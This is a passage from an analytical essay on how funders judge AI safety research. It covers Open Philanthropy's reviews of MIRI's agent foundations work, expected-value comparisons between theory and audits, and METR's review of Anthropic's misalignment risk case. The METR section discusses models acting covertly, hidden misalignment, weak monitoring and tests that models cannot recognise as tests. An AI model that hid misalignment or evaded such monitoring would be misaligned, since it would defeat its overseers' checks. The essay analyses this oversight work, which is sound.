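Both camps appear to compete for staff with the much larger body of other work at AI companies. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1% at one of them. A company that wanted more people working on present harms could find far more of them outside its safety team than in it. The review counts more than 500 full-time workers "in some sense" on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model in training until its outputs are acceptable. These workers are mostly the companies' ordinary training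 teams, and they improve the product as well as its safety. Machine unlearning, a much narrower subject, has between 10 and 50. These figures are rough guesses, since Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry.

Some donors pay for both kinds of work. Arb Research lists the MacArthur Foundation and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) among the funders of unlearning. MacArthur also helps lead Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that in October 2025 promised $500 million over five years for work on AI and society. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and planned to spend about $40 million on them over five months.

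These announcements don't give total funding for either field, and promised money may not yet have been granted. They do show that large new funding for AI and society appeared after years of prominent warnings about extinction, as we would expect from Krakovna's two growing pies. Both sums are also far smaller than the $25.2 billion that investors put into generative AI in 2023.

Governments have been less generous to both sides. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic research, began cancelling grants in April that it said no longer fitted its priorities, including grants on diversity and misinformation.

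The British decision comes closest of these to a confirmed case of diversion, since one institute ruled out a subject to concentrate on others. But its new priorities included fraud and child sexual abuse as well as chemical and biological weapons, so it did not simply shift its focus from present harms to distant ones. The American cuts fit the distraction claim poorly. Researchers who study discrimination lost grants because a new administration disapproved of the subject, and fear of superintelligence had little to do with it.

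### Whether lawmakers have changed the subject

The policy version of the claim has had the most careful examination from philosophers. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed it from newspaper articles and blog posts. As they set it out, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate the debate while they call for self-regulation.
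- It lets companies frame the debate around the future.
- It leads politicians to legislate for future systems.

A second premise says that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the talk caused most of these things. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation of the investment boom, and tobacco and energy executives have dominated policy debates by playing down risks. On legislation, they note that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills in 2024 on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported but accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data may help with present harms but not existential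 ones.

One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Their arguments do not depend on his affiliation, but their examples have become dated. In 2025 Newsom signed a law on the most advanced AI models after all, New York adopted one too, and President Trump had by then revoked Biden's order. Silva and Oduro cite the two state laws as signs that governments have turned from harms to the public towards catastrophic risks. A new law about catastrophes would confirm the distraction claim only if it had caused some measure against present harms to fail, and neither paper documents such a case.

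## How funders and reviewers judge a research agenda

A funder with one grant to give has to choose between the two kinds of research, even if they seldom take money from each other. The funder of an audit can check later whether the company fixed its product. A theory of agency may produce no comparable evidence for many years, so its funder has to trust people who can follow the mathematics, most of whom either work on the theory or have already decided to work on something else. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, faced this difficulty in 2016 when it considered a large grant to MIRI, and it published an unusual amount of its reasoning.

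### The 2016 review

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it thought noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection weighted towards work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what further hiring would achieve. Four of the results concerned logical uncertainty, and one concerned how a system can reason about programs like itself.

Four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) split the four written papers, with two advisors reading each. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda as a whole.

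Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes the questions that outside reviewers and advisors answered. The reviewers commented on each paper's novelty and correctness, and estimated how long a graduate student or a specialist would need to produce something similar. The advisors had to say whether the obstacle that worried MIRI was real, and how promising the work was compared with other safety research.

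A paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar shows how much the answers to these questions could differ. It concerns a program that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. Because of Löb's theorem, the program cannot fully trust a proof system as strong as its own. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume that a number of enormous infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist, and let each generation use up one of them. If a proof inside the system needs n of these sets, its conclusion is true if n + 1 exist. A program that can approve n generations of successors then installs one that can approve n − 1, and so on. They built the tools for this in HOL, a logic that computers use to check proofs.

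The outside reviewer called the work "an important milestone" and guessed that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project right away. The reviewer noted that nobody had tried it yet on an actual self-updating program. One advisor thought it about as promising as other proposals for safety research. The other called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research" because they expected real AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb.

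The other papers did less well. Overall, the reviewers considered the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy likened the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and its advisors thought a supervised student would have done much more. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund, though it called the second judgment especially tentative.

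Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after deciding that any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible. A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy doubted its own verdict because so few people were qualified to judge the work, and it thought other funders were unlikely to step in if the work turned out to be valuable. It also thought MIRI's recruits would mostly not have gone to the top AI laboratories. But it worried that MIRI had little practical experience of machine learning and that its undiplomatic manner had put mainstream researchers off the subject.

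### MIRI's reply

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, published the forecasts he had made before the reviews came in. These were his probabilities for the outside reviewers' opinions:

| Paper | Good | Middling | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 8% | 57% | 35% |
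| Optimal Predictors | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| Proof-Producing Reflection (Fallenstein and Kumar) | 10% | 65% | 25% |

The first three papers each had two outside reviews and the last had one. Soares therefore expected 2 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.08 + 2 × 0.25 + 0.10 = 1.16 good reviews out of seven. One paper got a clearly favourable review and "Optimal Predictors" got very mixed ones, so he was about right on the total but wrong about which paper would do best. He had also said he would be "quite surprised" if anyone thought the result in "Asymptotic Convergence" was incorrect, but one reviewer found several problems in the proofs and could not confirm the result. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague posted clarifications.

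The more important prediction was that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If so, an unimpressed review is only weak evidence against progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer is unimpressed 70% of the time when there has been real progress and 90% of the time when there has not, and that a funder initially puts the chance of real progress at 50%. One unimpressed review should lower that to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9), or 44%, while one favourable review should instead raise it to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%.

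Six unimpressed reviews, though, would lower the chance to 18% on the same numbers if the reviewers' reactions were independent. They probably weren't fully independent, since computer scientists share ideas about what a good paper looks like.

Before the review, Eliezer Yudkowsky had explained why good work might fail to impress. He expected the techniques that eventually make AI safe to have very simple cores, so reviewers who had not struggled with the problem would think they could have come up with them. If he is right, the time a graduate student would need to do the work is a poor measure of its value. But people can tell only in hindsight which simple ideas matter, so his argument could also be used to defend ideas that don't.

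Soares also objected to reviewing the papers one by one. He regarded "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" as a single result. The method in the first paper respects logical relations between statements, so two claims that cannot both be true never get probabilities adding up to more than 1. The method in the second learns statistical patterns, such as how often a certain digit turns up in π. MIRI was interested in the fact that the simple ways of doing these two things could not be combined, and working on that conflict led to logical induction.

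One advisor said they would rather see research like double Q-learning. Q-learning, a popular method by which an AI learns how good each action is, tends to be overoptimistic. Double Q-learning corrects this and had improved the performance of real systems. Soares agreed that this was good research, but he expected the machine-learning community to do it anyway, so he thought MIRI could add more elsewhere. He thought most of the disagreement came down to two other questions, which a closer reading of the papers would not have answered: how hard it is to align an AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research can change which kind of advanced AI people build first.

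Another objection to the choice of advisors is that all four had just written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with two other researchers, so they were already committed to a rival programme. That does not make them wrong, and people who know a small field well enough to judge it usually have a stake in it. Christiano, who had also collaborated with MIRI and had thought about these problems the longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the four about its work.

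Some outsiders still found the reviews damaging. In the comments on MIRI's fundraising appeal that autumn, Gregory Lewis called the comparison with a graduate student unfair, because the five results were only a selection. But he doubted that even experts needed long conversations with MIRI to see the value of its work. He bet Carl Shulman $1,000, at even odds, that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable.

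### A larger grant

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because of one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with similar credentials and enthusiasm.

In the example above, one favourable review raised the chance of real progress from 50% to 75%, but that assumes the funder asked only one person. If each of eight reviewers has a 10% chance of liking weak work, there is a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) that at least one will. The number of reviewers asked therefore matters as much as the quality of the one who approved.

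Open Philanthropy's advisors were still sceptical on balance, and the funder itself had become more confident only that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder that looks for a small chance of a very large success can reasonably pay for work that most of its advisors would reject. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement.

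According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, Open Philanthropy's $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and MIRI had to show it could raise the rest elsewhere, so other donors' judgments also counted. When Open Philanthropy later added about $2.65 million over two years, it saw the pros and cons much as before and based the amount on a committee's combined judgments.

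### How the programme ended

MIRI's own leaders lost confidence in the research. From 2017 to 2020 the institute concentrated on a new, engineering-heavy programme, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that this had "largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans and kept its agent foundations team the same size.

MIRI's 2024 strategy put policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and thought technical work would probably come too late unless they did. Harlan Stewart, of its communications team, announced a new group to study the technical side of AI regulation. Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with putting policy and communications first. She thought research was the institute's main strength beyond the short term, and that its experience with agent foundations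 could help produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards.

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in the time available. It had considered redirecting the team or hosting it as an independent group with separate funding. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. As of August, he still had no new funding.

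A commenter on the announcement asked what a pause in AI development would be for, if not for research of this kind. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that the institute still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders were not hopeful enough about agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. He thought it was good overall that the team existed.

The 2016 reviewers had doubted the agenda's relevance and its rate of progress, whereas MIRI's leaders attributed the closure to a lack of time, so the closure doesn't prove the reviewers right. MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about the whole field of technical alignment, including experiments on current models, so the closure is no evidence that the money should have gone to experiments.

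#### The advisors' forecast

The advisors strongly agreed that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036). Later events can test this claim. Open Philanthropy uses "transformative" for AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

The condition now looks likely to be met. Deep learning produced all of today's leading systems, and the AI Futures Project thinks AI better than top experts at virtually everything could arrive before 2028. Even in autumn 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI.

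The advisors' prediction has held up so far. In 2016 MIRI said its theory was meant to help by giving the developers of the first general AI systems techniques that were easier to understand and more reliable than those of the day. Instead, developers made neural networks much larger, and no result in agent foundations has visibly made a deployed model safer. But the advisors did not allow for AI that could prove major theorems. If such systems finish parts of the theory before anyone builds an uncontrollable AI, the theory could still be useful.

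### Dewey's estimate

In 2017, Dewey thought there was perhaps a 25% chance that HRAD's theories would apply to early advanced AI. He also took the shortage of supporters among AI researchers as evidence against the agenda. Based on both doubts, he estimated about a 20% chance that mature HRAD would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did relatively little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% after considering the other research that people would actually do.

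The step from 20% to 10% implies that, in half of the cases where HRAD would have helped, something else would do the job:

0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10

Dewey also put about 75% on other research being more promising, especially training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. One approach can be more promising than another without replacing it, so this isn't necessarily a 75% chance of making HRAD unnecessary. Multiplying 0.20 by 0.25 to get 5% would assume that it is, and that the two chances are independent. They may be linked, since theory is most likely to be needed where training on human examples goes wrong.

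These figures are impressions, and Dewey expected some of his views to be wrong. He gave MIRI more than a 1% chance of being closer to the truth, because he respected its researchers and they disagreed with him. He concluded that people should support enough HRAD research to keep learning whether it was useful, and that MIRI was already about the right size for that.

### From a probability to a grant

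A 10% chance of helping to prevent a catastrophe sounds like an excellent investment, but it refers to a whole mature field. A grant buys only a little more of that field. Its marginal value is roughly

importance × chance of success × share not otherwise done

Importance is the good that success would do. The last factor is the share of the work that nobody else would have paid for. Dewey's 10% already accounts for rival research that might make the theory unnecessary, so this factor should cover only the chance that someone else would fund the same theory. Otherwise, the rival research would count against the theory twice.

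Suppose a funder can give $1 million either to theorists or to an audit of hiring software. All the numbers are invented except Dewey's 10%. Solving the theorists' problem is worth 10,000 units of good, and a successful audit is worth 10. The grant raises the chance that the theory matures in time by 0.2 percentage points, and a mature theory has a 10% chance of helping. Nobody else would fund 90% of the theoretical work. The audit has a 50% chance of success, and there is a 50% chance someone else would have done it.

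Theory: 10,000 × (0.002 × 0.10) × 0.9 = 1.8

Audit: 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5

The audit wins, but changing a single input can reverse the result.

| Change | Theory | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| A mature theory has a 20% chance of helping | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| A regulator would probably do the audit anyway (share 0.2) | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| AI provers double the grant's effect on the theory | 3.6 | 2.5 |
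| AGI comes early and cuts that effect to a tenth | 0.18 | 2.5 |
| Another donor would probably fund the theory (share 0.3) | 0.6 | 2.5 |

Using Dewey's 20% instead of his 10% puts theory ahead, so the ranking depends on whether the estimate allows for other research. A 40% increase in the importance of the theorists' problem, in the grant's effect or in the theory's chance of helping would also put theory ahead. Nobody can estimate the effect of $1 million on a theory of agency to within a factor of ten, let alone 40%, so a calculation like this cannot rank the two fields. A funder can still use it to find the input on which two people disagree. Soares's answer about double Q-learning, for example, was about the share of the work that others would do anyway.

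### Peer review, forums and prizes

Ordinary peer review is valuable because experts look for mistakes, as the reviewer who found gaps in MIRI's proof did. But that reviewer also asked why MIRI hadn't used the standard methods of online learning, the field the paper seemed to belong to. Soares replied that those methods failed on the unusual problem MIRI was trying to solve. Peer review favours work that fits an existing field, such as a proof about a familiar problem or an experiment that improves on an accepted test. It can disadvantage new kinds of theory and investigations whose main contribution is obtaining records that nobody else had.

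Open Philanthropy's advisors had to decide whether a result would make AI safer, which conference reviewers seldom have to do. Most of the advisors disagreed with MIRI about how relevant its research was to AI safety.

Researchers in agent foundations often publish on forums such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where anyone can object and the researcher can answer within hours. Dewey posted his assessment on one of them, and Soares corrected his third premise in the comments. Forums suit half-finished conceptual work that no journal would take. But their readers are self-selected and many already share the writer's assumptions, so a popular post may show only that the community likes the conclusion. Lewis's bet with Shulman was a useful exception because they had to agree on what would prove one of them wrong.

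A prize avoids the need to judge proposals, since the funder pays only for an answer. MIRI told Open Philanthropy in 2016 that it would like to put $5 million into prizes for open technical questions in AI safety. Prizes work best for questions with a recognisable answer, such as whether a certain kind of theorem is true or whether a method can beat a given score. They are much less useful for deciding what "agent" should mean, or for long studies of employment, whose researchers need salaries before they have results.

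AI has made this limit more important. A team with access to a strong model might now win a prize for proving a precisely stated theorem within days, and the funder would get the theorem cheaply. But the funder would first have to choose a theorem worth proving, and AI has not yet made that part of agent foundations easy.

### Portfolios and theories of change

A funder who cannot tell which agenda is best can support several. Viktoriya Krakovna argued for this in 2017. She pointed out that researchers on long-term safety make different assumptions, above all about how closely future AI will resemble current systems. Researchers should learn a lot from experiments on current systems if the resemblance is close, but will need more theory if it isn't. Some of the work will turn out to be useless, but somebody is more likely to be right if the field covers several assumptions.

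The benefit depends on the approaches making different assumptions. If three independent approaches each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If all three depend on the same assumption and would all fail if it were false, the chance can be as low as 10%. The work of ten teams testing slightly different training methods on language models may therefore be less diverse than it looks.

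Krakovna's argument favours whichever reasonable approach has the fewest people. Open Philanthropy used similar reasoning for its first grant to MIRI, and agent foundations is still a very small part of safety research. But almost any neglected idea could be justified this way, so a funder also needs a minimum chance of success and a criterion for stopping. The argument also concerned only long-term safety. It doesn't help a funder decide how much to spend on work against discrimination in courts, which has a different goal and helps different people.

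Funders can look for a reason to stop by asking researchers for a theory of change, a written account of how their work is supposed to lead to the result they want. MIRI's 2016 account was clear enough that outsiders can now see where it broke down. The institute also gave a "very ambitious" target of 2020 for a version of AIXI that treats itself as part of the world. Researchers were still working on that problem in 2025. A missed target should lower one's estimate of how fast the theory is advancing, though it does not show that the theory is worthless.

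Judging research by its theory of change tends to favour near-term work, which needs fewer steps to have an effect. An auditor can write that a company will see the error rates, fear bad publicity and fix the product, and can then check each step. A theorist's plan may include a step such as "AI companies adopt the theory", which depends on people the theorist has never met. But this method is biased against research whose uses are hard to foresee. In 1936 Alan Turing could not have written a convincing plan leading from his paper on computation to the computer industry.

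### Reviewing the safety of a system

AI companies now invite outsiders to review the claim that a particular set of models is safe enough, which is quite different from reviewing a research agenda. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misalignment into eight claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Others concern the harm that known or hidden misalignment might do, and whether safeguards would probably limit it.

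One of the claims is that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed a severe flaw that affects a model's behaviour across the board. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately designed training to go wrong, a study of how it trained the models in question, and tests of their behaviour. All of this evidence comes from actual models rather than from theorems about agents.

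In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. But they attributed the low risk mostly to the limits of the models' capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

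That reassurance will weaken as the models improve, so the review gives funders a rough list of what Anthropic will need next: better evidence about alignment, tests that a model cannot recognize as tests, and monitoring that works. Researchers can do most of this work by experiment. Theorists could still help with one of the weaknesses Anthropic lists, which is that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. Experience with earlier models is least useful for anticipating such changes, although nobody has yet offered a theory that predicts them.

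The terms of the review were also weak. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report, described their work as relatively lightweight, and gave Anthropic the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions in response to its comments. METR had much better access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), including extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted parts. METR agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

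MIRI had some influence over its own assessment in 2016 too, since it picked the papers and read the write-up before publication. But any mathematician could check its published proofs for errors without its permission, whereas outsiders need a company's permission to check its account of its unreleased models.

### Theory or experiment in 2026

Large funders now spend heavily on experimental safety research. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, best known for its experiments on AI control, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. By the standards Dewey used in 2017, funding this work is an easy choice because it applies to the AI that companies are building, many machine-learning researchers understand it, and the people it trains can move to other safety projects.

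Dewey's other standard, whether someone else would do the work, can favour theory. Coefficient Giving now applies a version of it in *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new safety projects on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". The wording doesn't favour either method, so a theorist with a neglected problem or an engineer who wants to build better monitoring could apply.

The length of a grant may matter more than a funder's stated preferences. In 2016 Open Philanthropy expected to reassess MIRI after two years and wanted a case that would be easier to evaluate by then. Two years is enough for several rounds of experiments on language models, but a theorist may need that long to find out that a definition was wrong. Funders have good reason to want quick results if AGI is likely in 2027 or 2028, but if it takes much longer, those who insist on quick results will have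 neglected the research that most needed an early start.

The source of the money makes this worse. Stan ties $40 billion a year of future funding to the stock-market listings of two AI companies, and Anthropic has since gone public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on a draft reported that Claude estimated 10%, and would have guessed higher, if anything. Chen suspects that major donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, who provides much of Coefficient Giving's money, have much of their wealth invested in AI.

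Another commenter suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth far less if AI had stalled. That may be true of funding for tests on the next model, but funding for a theory of agency would be worth more, because the theory gets most of its expected value from cases where AGI is late and there is time to finish it. In those cases, AI shares are also most likely to have fallen and donors are least able to pay. A funder who wants work on the theory to continue through a slowdown would have to set the money aside while the shares are still high.
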